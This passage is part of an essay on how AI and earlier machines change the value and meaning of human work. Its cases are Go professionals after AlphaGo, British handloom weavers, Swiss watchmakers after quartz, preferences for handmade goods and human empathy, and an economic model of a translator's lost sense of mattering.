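A comparison among Korean players suggests that the new programs, rather than some other change, caused the improvement after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

The same review reports that Choi and colleagues found that players improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of a strong free program appearing in early 2017. The gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. How players used the programs may also have mattered. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin and others, 2020), found that seeing the AI's reasoning seemed to help people play better.

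There is less evidence on how AI has affected the gap between strong and weak players. *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (서울신문, 2026) reports a July 2026 lecture in which Lee argued that AI has widened the gap because the best players make better use of it. Shin Jin-seo fits this description. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, a Guangzhou newspaper, 2026) reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5 percent of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. But one exceptional player cannot settle the question, since he might have pulled ahead of his rivals without AI.

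### Whether everyone now plays alike

The rise in novelty seems to contradict Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, which reports that openings have become more uniform and that many players and fans find them repetitive. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's choices more and more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017.

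Both can be true because the novelty score compares a game with earlier games, while the other measure compares human moves with a program's. If every professional abandons the old openings for the same few new ones, each game may depart from the historical record early and still look familiar to anyone who watched last month's tournaments.

Shin and colleagues checked whether players were only repeating sequences that AI had already played. They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if those games had come before the human ones, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. But at sixty moves a game, that is only about 10,000 openings, and a professional who studies with KataGo every day sees many lines that such a sample would miss. The novelty score also treats a sequence as new if it differs from an old one by a single move, while spectators who complain of repetition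 are probably thinking of the general shape of the opening.

### The players who stayed

Most professionals carried on. Lee's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, still plays professionally and trains with AI. He told The New York Times that players are trying to close the gap but are still far from it. Ke Jie had won four world championships when he lost to AlphaGo in 2017, and he has since won four more.

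The 羊城晚报 article explains how the professionals' attitude changed. It describes the 2016 match as a test of whether AI could beat a person, and Ke Jie's match as a way to see how fast AI was improving. By the third match, in 2026, players had long accepted that they could not win on even terms, and Shin Jin-seo played as a pupil testing himself against his teacher. The program's third move wrecked his preparation for the first game, and he apologised to viewers for losing too easily. He still had a standard to meet, but it no longer required being better than the machine.

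Top players also still win large prizes. Wang Xinghao of China won 300 million won at the LG Cup in June 2026, and the runner-up got 100 million, according to Star News Korea (2026). Shin Jin-seo earned 250 million won and a car from his three games against KataGo. By 2023, he had won more than a billion won in prizes in each of four consecutive years, as Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* reports. These are the earnings of a few stars, and it is harder to establish how lower-ranked professionals are doing or whether fewer children take lessons. *Opening strategies in the game of go* calls AI a boon to the game, because Lee's defeat made Go famous and the programs are good teachers. AI may well have increased interest in Go, but that would not necessarily help professionals make a living.

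As in chess, paid competition depends on keeping programs out of the games themselves. When the little-known Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo in a semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, one of Li's teammates accused him of using AI. The Chinese Weiqi (Go) Association investigated for weeks and found no evidence of cheating. According to KION, players called AI cheating an existential threat to the sport.

### Better players with less reason to play

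Lee does not dispute that people have improved. In September 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise when they learn from AI, according to Financial News, and he described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the distance between heaven and earth. His complaint is about the purpose of that skill. Players who want to beat other people have better teachers than ever, but those who want to discover how Go should be played have to start from what the programs have already found.

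It is uncertain how far Lee's experience applies to others. He is one man, he was also in a dispute with his association, and younger players were already overtaking him when he played AlphaGo at 33. Ke Jie took his own defeat at least as hard and kept winning, but he was 19. Lee has also told the story many times since, to audiences who come to hear about AI, and stories tend to get simpler with retelling. But his remark about an entity that cannot be defeated dates from the week he retired.

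The number who stayed is not a reliable guide either. A celebrity who leaves can find work at a university or in television, whereas a mid-ranked professional who feels the same way may keep playing because he has no other way to make a living. Others may have decided against the profession before anyone had heard of them. Some of those who stayed never wanted what Lee wanted. He had spent more than twenty years as a professional hoping to be the player others followed, while Shin Jin-seo was about sixteen when AlphaGo won, young enough to build his ambitions around learning from a stronger player.

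## Handcrafts after machine production

Go professionals can still sell contests between people now that programs play better than they do, but craftsmen sell objects, and a buyer who only wants the object can get it from a factory. Some crafts have lasted as luxury trades and many more as hobbies, but competition with machines left Britain's handloom weavers in poverty.

### The handloom weavers

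In 1780 about 37,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, mostly in their own cottages. Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. New spinning machines then made yarn so plentiful that manufacturers needed far more people to weave it, and by 1820 there were 240,000 weavers. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that between 1793 and 1817 they earned nearly twice what they would have earned without the boom. They set their own hours, and many took Mondays off, a custom called Saint Monday.

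Handloom weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to replace them. William Horrocks's power loom, patented in 1802, was the first to succeed commercially. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The slower machine could compete because factories ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than a handloom weaver earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one woman, with an assistant, run two looms. By 1860 power looms averaged 200 crossings a minute, but they had started taking work from handloom weavers while the looms were still slower.

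| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their employment did. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), a weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806, about twice a cotton factory worker's wage. Weavers' pay fell to 99 pence by 1820, when factory workers still earned about 120, and to 75 pence by 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly pay had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning for help and had some reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them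 described much the same decline.

The power loom cannot have been the only cause of the fall in hand weavers' pay. By 1820 their pay had already fallen by 59 percent, but power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Hand weaving was easy to learn, and 56,000 more people had taken it up since 1806. Pay could also fall for translators whose work becomes correcting machine drafts, if employers decide that less experienced people can do the correcting.

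Hundreds of thousands of people nevertheless went on weaving. The historian David Landes thought they were too obstinate to trade their independence for better-paid factory discipline, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, similarly describes a weaver who "clung to his liberty" as his earnings fell. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that most of them had nowhere to go. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, no other industry nearby was booming, and machines had already taken over much of the spinning. This makes the weavers weaker evidence that people will give up a great deal of money for work they find meaningful. Their independence was also worth less by the 1830s, when weavers who were said to have worked four days a week in the good years were working perhaps fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

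Poverty can keep a craft going for decades even if nobody finds it more worthwhile. Hand weaving lasted longer in Ulster because manufacturers could hire a man for about a shilling a day. In the 1840s people there still wove linen by hand, although power looms could weave it with minor changes. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose and manufacturers brought in power looms.

By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Handlooms eventually became, in Allen's words, "play things for the artsy-craftsy middle class". Hand weaving survived, but most of the people who later did it for pleasure were not those who had lost their living from it.

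### Swiss watches after quartz

A mechanical watch runs on a wound spring and gears. A quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal, keeps better time and has far fewer parts. The Swiss had a quartz prototype in 1962, but Japanese companies learned to mass-produce the watches faster and more cheaply. One watchmaker remembered colleagues in the 1980s who considered quartz "beneath them" and refused to work on it. Employment in the Swiss industry fell from nearly 90,000 in 1970 to 30,000 in 1988, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Watch industry workforce reaches record high*. Landes, writing about watches in 1983, said farewell to the master craftsmen.

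By 2008 the Swiss had regained the 55 percent share of the world's watch exports by value that they held before quartz watches arrived. In *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, Raffaelli (2013) studied how this happened by classifying 700 advertisements that Swiss companies placed in trade journals between 1970 and 2008, and by interviewing 115 executives, retailers, collectors and other people connected with the industry.

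Until 1982, 71 percent of the advertisements made claims about how useful or functional the watch was. In 1983 Swatch introduced cheap plastic quartz watches that people bought as fashion accessories, and a year later only 8 percent of the advertisements mentioned a mechanical watch. Mechanical watches then returned as luxury goods. They appeared in 63 percent of the advertisements in 1996 and 78 percent in 2006, when none mentioned quartz.

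The companies had stopped arguing that their watches were more precise, because they could not win that argument, and advertised their history instead. Before 1983, about 5 percent of the advertisements gave the company's founding date. From 1990 on, 28 percent did, and almost half stressed that the watch was Swiss. Patek Philippe told customers that they never really owned its watches and were only looking after them for the next generation.

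Advertisements and sales changed together, but this does not prove that the advertisements brought customers back. *The Swiss Watch Industry* also credits mergers that formed multinational companies and the move of some production abroad, which kept costs under control. Quartz helped too. Swatch's quartz watches restored the industry's finances and confidence, and even Jean-Claude Biver, a champion of traditional watchmaking, later said that quartz had saved the industry.

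Buyers now pay a very large premium for mechanical watches. The averages in this table are the export values in FH's *Swiss watch exports* (2025) divided by the number of watches.

| Swiss wristwatches exported in 2024 | Mechanical | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5.4 million | 10.0 million |
| Value in Swiss francs | 21.2 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Average export price | about 3,950 | about 360 |

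These prices include more than a human-origin premium, because buyers also pay for gold, a famous name and a way to display wealth. Mechanical watches are also not necessarily handmade, since companies need a good deal of machinery to export more than five million a year.

The industry has also grown by selling fewer watches at higher prices. The number of mechanical watches exported fell by 29 percent between 2018 and 2024, while their value rose by 30 percent. *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) reports Deloitte's finding that the number of Swiss watches of all kinds exported fell by 43 percent between 2016 and 2025, while their average price rose by 133 percent. Demand has held up so far. The value of exports fell by 1.7 percent in 2025 (FH, *Swiss watch exports in 2025*), then rose by 3.4 percent in the first ten months of 2026 (La Télé, *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent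 de 9,1 % en octobre*, 2026).

The Swiss watch industry employed 64,807 people in 2025, according to Insight Luxury's *Swiss watch industry records first decline in employment* (2025). That is more than twice as many as in 1988 but over a quarter fewer than in 1970. The figure includes people who make quartz watches. The recovery came too late for many of those who lost their jobs. A watchmaker dismissed at forty in 1975 would have been eighty-seven when employment rose back above 60,000 in 2022.

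The watchmakers recovered by selling mechanical watches as heirlooms, which quartz did not offer. The translator could also offer something beyond accuracy to the novelist who asks for her by name, because he may value her ear and their long acquaintance. The court wants an accurate ruling, so she can hardly win its work that way.

### Why buyers prefer handmade things

Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer studied a more modest premium in four studies published in 2015. People were more attracted to a product when told it was handmade rather than machine-made. Much of this "handmade effect" came from feeling that handmade things symbolically "contain love". Love still mattered when the researchers checked other explanations, including effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and the maker's pride.

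The effect depended on why people were buying. They were more inclined to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients. They would also pay more for a handmade gift if they wanted to convey love than if they wanted the best-performing product. *Made with Love*, from Australia's Queensland University of Technology, adds that emotional language about handmade goods appeals to shoppers who choose gifts carefully. It advises sellers not to slow down hurried shoppers with details of how the product was made.

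A potter whose mugs people buy as wedding presents may gain a lot from the handmade effect. Someone who makes ordinary mugs for an office kitchen can expect to gain much less, and a court translator almost nothing, because the translator's readers want the best-performing product.

### The same work with a human or an AI label

A handmade mug often differs from a factory mug in ways that buyers can see. Pictures and poems allow a stricter test, because researchers can show people the same work and change only what they are told about its origin.

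In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings made by an AI program, but labelled some at random as the work of a human. The human label alone led people to rate the paintings higher for beauty, profundity and worth, and to like them more. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main result.

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT imitate ten well-known poets and asked 1,634 people to tell the imitations from the real poems. The readers were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they often took the AI's poems for human ones. Another 696 people rated the poems and gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by an AI, whether or not this was true. Those told nothing about the origin tended to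 rate the AI's poems higher than the human ones.

Most of the readers were not experts, and the AI's poems may have appealed to them because they were easier to understand. An experienced reader of Emily Dickinson would probably have done better. But the AI's poems came from an early version of ChatGPT, and 2026 models are much stronger.

If people will pay more for human work but cannot recognise it, anyone with a convincing label can charge the higher price. A dishonest seller can put a human name on a machine's poem, while a poet may have no way to prove that she wrote hers. Buyers who suspect this have less reason to pay extra for any poem sold as human work.

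Other trades can offer better evidence. A jeweller can open a watch and show the customer the gears, and a Swiss federal agency is responsible for protecting the country's name as a mark of origin. But the label "Swiss" does not guarantee that a particular person did the work, and some of the industry's production has moved abroad. Chess organisers can investigate a suspicious player, but nobody watches a novelist write. The novelist who asks for the translator by name has met her, but he cannot tell from the finished pages how much of the work she did.

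Ratings of pictures are also a poor guide to how many people could earn a living from the premium. Participants in an experiment can prefer a human painting without paying for it, but a customer has to prefer it by enough to pay for the painter's hours, and to keep paying when thousands of other painters offer the same thing. Swiss watchmakers have found such customers, but with an unusually famous product and rich buyers around the world, and they still employ fewer people than in 1970. Their success may also depend partly on scarcity, because if every trade sold handmade luxuries, they would all compete for the same rich customers.

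### Making things for pleasure

People who make things for themselves do not need customers to value their work. In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described the IKEA effect, named after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home. In one experiment, people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while people given an identical box already assembled bid 48 cents.

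Another experiment used origami. Beginners bid about 23 cents for the frogs and cranes they had folded, almost as much as other people bid for an expert's work (27 cents). The beginners expected others to share their opinion, but other people offered only 5 cents for the beginners' work. So the beginners valued what they had made, but they could not have made a living by selling it.

The effect disappeared when people did not finish the object or had to take it apart, which fits the loss of interest among Ariely's Lego builders. People also seem to value their own choices. Discover's *Why We Love the Crap We Make* reports that in experiments by Schreier, one of the researchers behind the handmade effect, people would pay twice as much for a product they had customised as for an identical one off the shelf. About half of the extra value came from the product suiting their taste and half from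 the effort they put in.

People don't need to do better than a machine to benefit from a handcraft. A knitter knows that a factory can make a more even jumper in a fraction of the time, and that she can buy one for less than the wool costs her. In an online survey of 3,545 knitters, which Jill Riley, Betsan Corkhill and Clare Morris published in 2013, people said they knitted to relax, relieve stress and be creative. People who knitted more frequently reported feeling calmer and happier, and those who knitted in groups also reported more social contact. However, the sample came from a website for knitting enthusiasts, so it would have missed people who had tried knitting and hated it.

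Helen Keyes and colleagues (2024) used a more representative sample in *Creating arts and crafting positively predicts subjective wellbeing*, drawn from a government survey of 7,182 adults in England. About 37 percent had done some art or craft in the past year. Those who had were happier, more satisfied with their lives and more inclined to feel that life was worthwhile than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for age, health, employment and local deprivation. Taking part in crafts was associated with at least as large a difference in the feeling that life was worthwhile as having a job.

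That comparison suggests that a hobby could replace work, but the researchers did not assign anyone to take up a craft, and people who already feel that life is worthwhile may be more inclined to start one. Most working-age adults also have jobs, which give them an income, colleagues and a timetable. The survey does not show whether a craft would help someone who had lost all three as much.

In Jahoda's terms, a craft can supply activity and, for those who join a group, social contact. It provides less time structure, because nobody minds if a jumper is a month late, and less status to a person who has to explain that it is not her job. Sense of purpose varies more. A grandmother who knits for a particular child makes a difference in one respect, because only she can give the child a jumper she made. Her grandchildren's birthdays may give her reasons to knit for twenty years, but not enough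 knitting to fill forty hours a week.

Hobbies also rarely replace what someone had in a trade. A handloom weaver in 1830 could have woven for pleasure if he had had any spare time or money. He would have kept his skill, but other people would no longer have needed his cloth. The translator already has a hobby, translating poems into French on Sundays. If the court stopped sending her rulings, she could translate poems all week, but lawyers would no longer call her to argue about a word.

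## Jobs people want a human to do

Handloom weavers lost their living because most customers did not care whether a person or a machine had woven their cloth. Someone choosing who will lead a parent's funeral may care a great deal, and might refuse a machine even if it spoke better than any priest. If enough people feel this way about a job, the people who do it are protected from better machines in a way that translators are not. In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to find out how many occupations Americans see this way. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people value sympathy less when it comes from an AI.

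### Doubts about performance and objections in principle

A person may oppose using AI in a job because they expect it to do the job badly, in which case a better AI should change their mind, or because they think it wrong however well it works. Friis and Riley tried to separate these attitudes by asking the same people twice. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, add that each person rated ten occupations and the imagined AI also worked "at a much lower cost".

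With current AI, most raters supported automation in 30 percent of the occupations, and with the imagined AI, in 58 percent. Much of the opposition therefore concerned quality or cost, and it faded for jobs such as clerk and data entry keyer. The Finnish respondents raised doubts of this kind when they gave data security and dangerous errors as reasons to keep human translators.

To measure objections in principle, Friis and Riley asked people how strongly they agreed with seven statements, for example that "this job should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and called a job morally repugnant to automate only if the 95 percent confidence interval around its average (the range that probably contains the true average) was entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard, including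 clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Many of these jobs involve caring for people, managing emotions, speaking in public or spiritual leadership.

If none of the 12 percent of occupations rated repugnant to automate won majority support for automation, roughly 30 percent of occupations fall between the two groups. Most raters did not want a better and cheaper AI to take over these jobs, but they did not clearly find the idea repugnant either. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so the confidence intervals are wide, and an occupation with an average slightly above 4 would not have counted as repugnant. A larger survey might well put more than 12 percent off-limits. The share of jobs that are off-limits may also differ from 12 percent, because some occupations employ far more people than others.

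A deeper difficulty is that respondents may not have been able to imagine what the survey asked them to. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for an AI to outperform a priest at hearing confession. Someone who thinks confession needs a human listener will reject the AI, but perhaps because they don't believe it could do the job at all. Lederman made a similar point about parents, whose care is part of what the child gets.

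People may also want a human to do only some of the tasks in a job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A survey that asked about lecturing as a whole would miss this distinction.

### The same reply with a human or an AI label

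Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested the preference for human sympathy in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The project included nine studies with 6,282 participants, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. In one of them, described in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited sixty seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed another participant was writing theirs, while others believed it came from an AI.

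People rated a reply as more empathic when they thought a human had written it. They also reported more comfort, a stronger feeling of being understood, and less annoyance and distress. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that the gap depended on what the reply offered. When Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that showed an understanding of the person's feelings, labeling them as human or AI made almost no difference. When the replies expressed shared feeling or concern, people rated them higher if they believed a human had written them.

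In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants could also choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and some were willing to wait days or weeks. Some would wait for a human to read what they had written even if they got no reply.

Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same, so their experiments show only the effect of the label. In real life the texts differ too, and the AI's may be better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose repeatedly between a human reply and an AI reply, both honestly labeled. Student research assistants wrote the human replies for the first two studies, and other people wrote them for the last two.

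| Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Student research assistants (new participants) | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Crisis responders and others whose replies had rated highly | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Online workers, replying to the participant's own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People chose humans somewhat more often, but then rated the AI's replies as better. The AI's lead was smallest against carefully selected human replies, which suggests that much of its advantage came from being compared with mediocre human replies. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, also finds in the wider research that AI's wording raises ratings while the AI label lowers them.

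The balance between these effects varies. Wenger and colleagues mention a study in which medical professionals compared doctors' answers on an online forum with an AI's, without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI's in 78.6 percent of 585 cases. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which human therapy transcripts scored much higher once readers knew who had produced them. They scored higher even for factual correctness, though the facts were the same. This complicates Friis and Riley's distinction, since it suggests that people who dislike having an AI in a role may also judge its performance more harshly.

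### Reasons for wanting a person

One explanation is that people value human attention because giving it is a sacrifice. A friend who spends an hour on your troubles gives up that hour, whereas an AI can answer thousands of people at once. This would explain why some of Rubin and colleagues' participants wanted a human to read their story even if no reply followed. Wenger and colleagues asked people how much effort they thought had gone into each reply. In their second study, one extra point of perceived effort went with an extra point of empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies. So effort seemed to count for more when it came from a person. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which is strange if they valued effort as a sacrifice. They may have been judging how thorough the reply was, or answering as if the AI were a person.

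People also want a human to do some jobs because someone should answer for the decisions. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience makes people think longer about choices for which others could blame them. An AI that sentences a criminal or rejects a loan application has no conscience, and the people operating it may escape guilt by leaving the moral burden to the program. This reason applies even to jobs in which nobody expects tenderness. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), AI making hiring decisions without human review scored 2.73 for acceptability, close to a robot caring for an elderly parent (2.82), AI deciding university admissions (2.90) and AI giving medical advice without a professional (2.98).

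The argument for accountable humans works only if the human makes the decision. A judge who signs forty AI-drafted rulings in a morning would take the blame for them, but she would have little time to consider whether they were just. Even if she read each one carefully, a court would need fewer judges than it does when they write the rulings themselves. The court might also ask the translator to certify a machine's French version, in which case she would be needed mainly so that people could complain to someone about mistakes. Some defendants might also give up an accountable human judge for a machine that convicted fewer innocent people.

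Finally, people may want someone who is vulnerable in the same ways they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that AI may be unable to provide two parts of empathy, physical presence and shared vulnerability. A hospital chaplain at a deathbed, for example, knows that she will die too. Rubin and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, because whether a reply was labeled as human or AI mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling.

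But a listener who is part of your social world can also gossip about you or think less of you. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports mixed reactions to a stress-support chatbot. One user disliked "the fact that it was not a real person", while another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated.

### How firm the preference is

In three experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants had to choose between a chatbot and a human stranger to discuss a recent emotional experience with, and between 63 and 76 percent chose the chatbot. Those who chose it expected about as much emotional support from it as from a person, and much less judgement. Wenger and colleagues had offered single written replies rather than a conversation, so their participants had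 less reason to worry about what a stranger would think of them.

In two of the experiments, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant. The AI got clearly better ratings than the humans only from people who had wanted an AI. People who had asked for a human and got one reported less emotional support than they had expected, and were no happier with the conversation than people who had asked for an AI and got a human. The listeners were untrained strangers, so the results may not apply to therapists or friends, but they show that people who want a human won't necessarily be satisfied with the one they get.

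A short conversation changed what people said they would choose next time. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a person. Shi and colleagues also ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

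| Daily conversations were about | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Talking about themselves with a chatbot made people more willing to confide in an AI and less inclined to choose a human. After a month, nearly three quarters of them would still choose a human, though the question did not specify a stranger, so they may have had friends or family in mind. The study enrolled 2,539 people, and those who dropped out may have liked the chatbot less, so the shift could be smaller among people in general. It could also be larger over the years that people will use these systems.

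Age differences also suggest that the preference for humans may weaken. In Boston University's *Generations, genders differ when it comes to AI replacing people* (2022), Americans aged 18 to 34 were over 30 percentage points more receptive than those over 55 to AI replacing trial judges, spiritual advisers and leaders of congregations. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the young may become less receptive as they age. If they don't, Friis and Riley's list of protected jobs could shrink as younger generations replace older ones.

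Therapy is among the jobs that Americans in the occupation survey would keep human, yet Shi and colleagues cite evidence that around a quarter of people use AI for emotional support. The two can be consistent, since someone can object to a clinic replacing its therapists and still confide in a chatbot late at night, when no therapist is available. But if enough people do this, some therapists will lose clients even if no one replaces them with AI.

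Nobody in these studies had to pay for a human. Friis and Riley's respondents heard that the AI would be much cheaper, but they could reject it without paying anything. Wenger and colleagues' participants could have a human reply for free and still chose the AI around 40 percent of the time. People with a preference that mild might not pay a therapist's hourly fee. The willingness to wait weeks for a human is better evidence of a strong preference, since waiting is a burden, though it's easier to be patient in an experiment than in a crisis.

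Price matters less where the public can require a human for everyone. Voters could require human judges by law even if many defendants would accept a machine, much as chess federations ban engines for all players. Therapy is harder to protect this way, because a law keeping AI out of clinics would not stop people from talking to a chatbot at home.

### Wanted as a human, or for one's skill

A therapist whose clients insist on a human still makes a difference, as a court translator did before machine translation improved.

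A therapist may still be disappointed by what her clients want from her. She may have trained for eight years to notice what a client is avoiding and to judge when to mention it. If an AI notices sooner, and clients keep coming to her because they want to sit with a person, they still need her, but no longer for the ability she is proudest of. In self-determination theory's terms, her work would still meet her need for relatedness, but her sense of competence would need a new basis. The participants who would wait for any human to read their story were asking for something any literate adult could provide.

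More encouragingly, the table of human and AI replies shows that people chose humans most often, and the AI's lead almost disappeared, when the human replies came from crisis responders and other good writers. People can want a human who is also good at the job, as chess spectators do when they follow Carlsen instead of the engines. A therapist can take pride in being better than other therapists if clients notice the difference.

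Using AI to get better at these jobs could backfire. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a supposedly human reply less when they suspected that AI had helped to write it. A counsellor who uses AI to improve her letters may send wiser letters that comfort people less. If she hides the help, her clients may feel betrayed when they find out, a reaction that Friis and Riley's respondents associated with some jobs. An accountant can check a tax return with AI without this problem, because the client wants the right figure.

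The experiments studied the people receiving help, so these conclusions about the people giving it are inferences. Shi and colleagues had about 500 human listeners in their conversations but left them out of the main analysis. Nobody knows whether those listeners would have found it rewarding to be chosen over an AI, or dispiriting to learn that most people had wanted the AI.

The experiments also involved strangers, whereas many of the protected jobs depend on long acquaintance. A child who has spent a year with one nursery worker wants her when he falls over, and another kind adult will not do as well. Part of her skill is knowing that he calms down faster if she doesn't make a fuss, which she could only have learned by being with him. This makes it hard to separate his wanting her as a person from his needing her skill. A judge who sees each defendant once, or a crisis responder who answers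 each caller once, has much less chance to become irreplaceable in this way.

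## Employees who know an AI could do their task

Therapists whose clients insist on a human can expect to be needed however good AI gets, but most office workers can't, because their employers want a product, such as a report, a slogan or a ruling in French. Many of these workers know that an AI could produce it. For now, most still have the job, along with its deadlines, colleagues and pay. Economists and psychologists have started to ask whether the knowledge alone changes anything, such as how worthwhile the work feels, how hard people try, or how much money it would take to make them stop.

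### How a machine can change a job it never does

Gans assumes that workers value both the usefulness of their work and the difference they make. A machine that could do the work reduces only the difference they make, whether or not their employer uses it. People accept lower pay for work they value, so employers must pay more to fill a job that has lost some of its meaning.

To use invented figures, suppose a bank would pay the translator 200 euros a day for work that means nothing to her. Knowing that her translations are useful is worth 20 euros a day to her, and knowing that the defendant depends on her is worth another 30. She will therefore translate for 150 euros a day, and the client pays that. Then a company invents a machine that translates equally well and costs 160 euros a day to run.

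| Invented figures, in euros a day | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank would pay her | 200 | 200 |
| Worth to her of doing something useful | 20 | 20 |
| Worth to her of making a difference | 30 | 0 |
| Lowest pay for which she will translate | 150 | 180 |
| Cost of running the machine | – | 160 |

The translator used to accept 150 euros, less than the machine costs. Now that the defendant no longer depends on her, she wants 180, which is more than the machine costs, so the client saves money by replacing her with it.

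If she has an old contract, she may bear the loss herself. Suppose the contract pays 190 euros a day for three more years. Before the machine, translating was worth 40 euros a day more to her than the bank job. Now it is worth only 10 more, so she stays at the same pay and bears the whole 30-euro loss as lower job satisfaction. With a contract at 165, she could absorb only 15 of the 30 euros before the bank job became the better choice, so the client would have to add the other 15 to keep her.

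The company that invented the machine gains from the translator's loss. It can charge the client up to 20 euros a day above the running cost, because hiring her now costs 180. If she were still willing to work for 150, it could not charge anything above the running cost. With the full 20 euro markup, the client pays 30 euros a day more than before, the company earns 20, and the translator is as well off at the bank as she was translating. The company profits even though the three together are 10 euros a day worse off, before counting the cost of developing the machine.

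The same reasoning affects which jobs inventors choose to automate. Another employee might earn 175 euros a day, not feel that the work makes a difference, and also cost 160 euros a day to replace. The company could charge only 15 euros a day for that machine, so it would rather automate the translator's job, although she is paid less and finds more meaning in her work.

Some clients will never use the machine, perhaps because their documents are secret. Their translators have still lost the feeling of being needed, and either the client pays them more or they put up with the loss. The inventor does not deal with these clients and has no reason to consider the loss. Economists call a loss like this, which falls on people outside the transaction, an externality.

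In the abstract of the first version of his paper, Gans also wrote that a developer might profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, since the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive. Unlike better quality, publicity alone weakens human work without improving the output. Gans left demonstrations out of the revised abstract.

This depends on how much workers care about making a difference and whether they notice when they make less of one. If learning about the machine had reduced the translator's satisfaction by only 5 euros' worth, the client could have kept her for 155 euros and would not have bought the machine. The size of that loss can't be derived from a model, so the evidence has to come from studies of people.

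### The same slogans from a person or an AI

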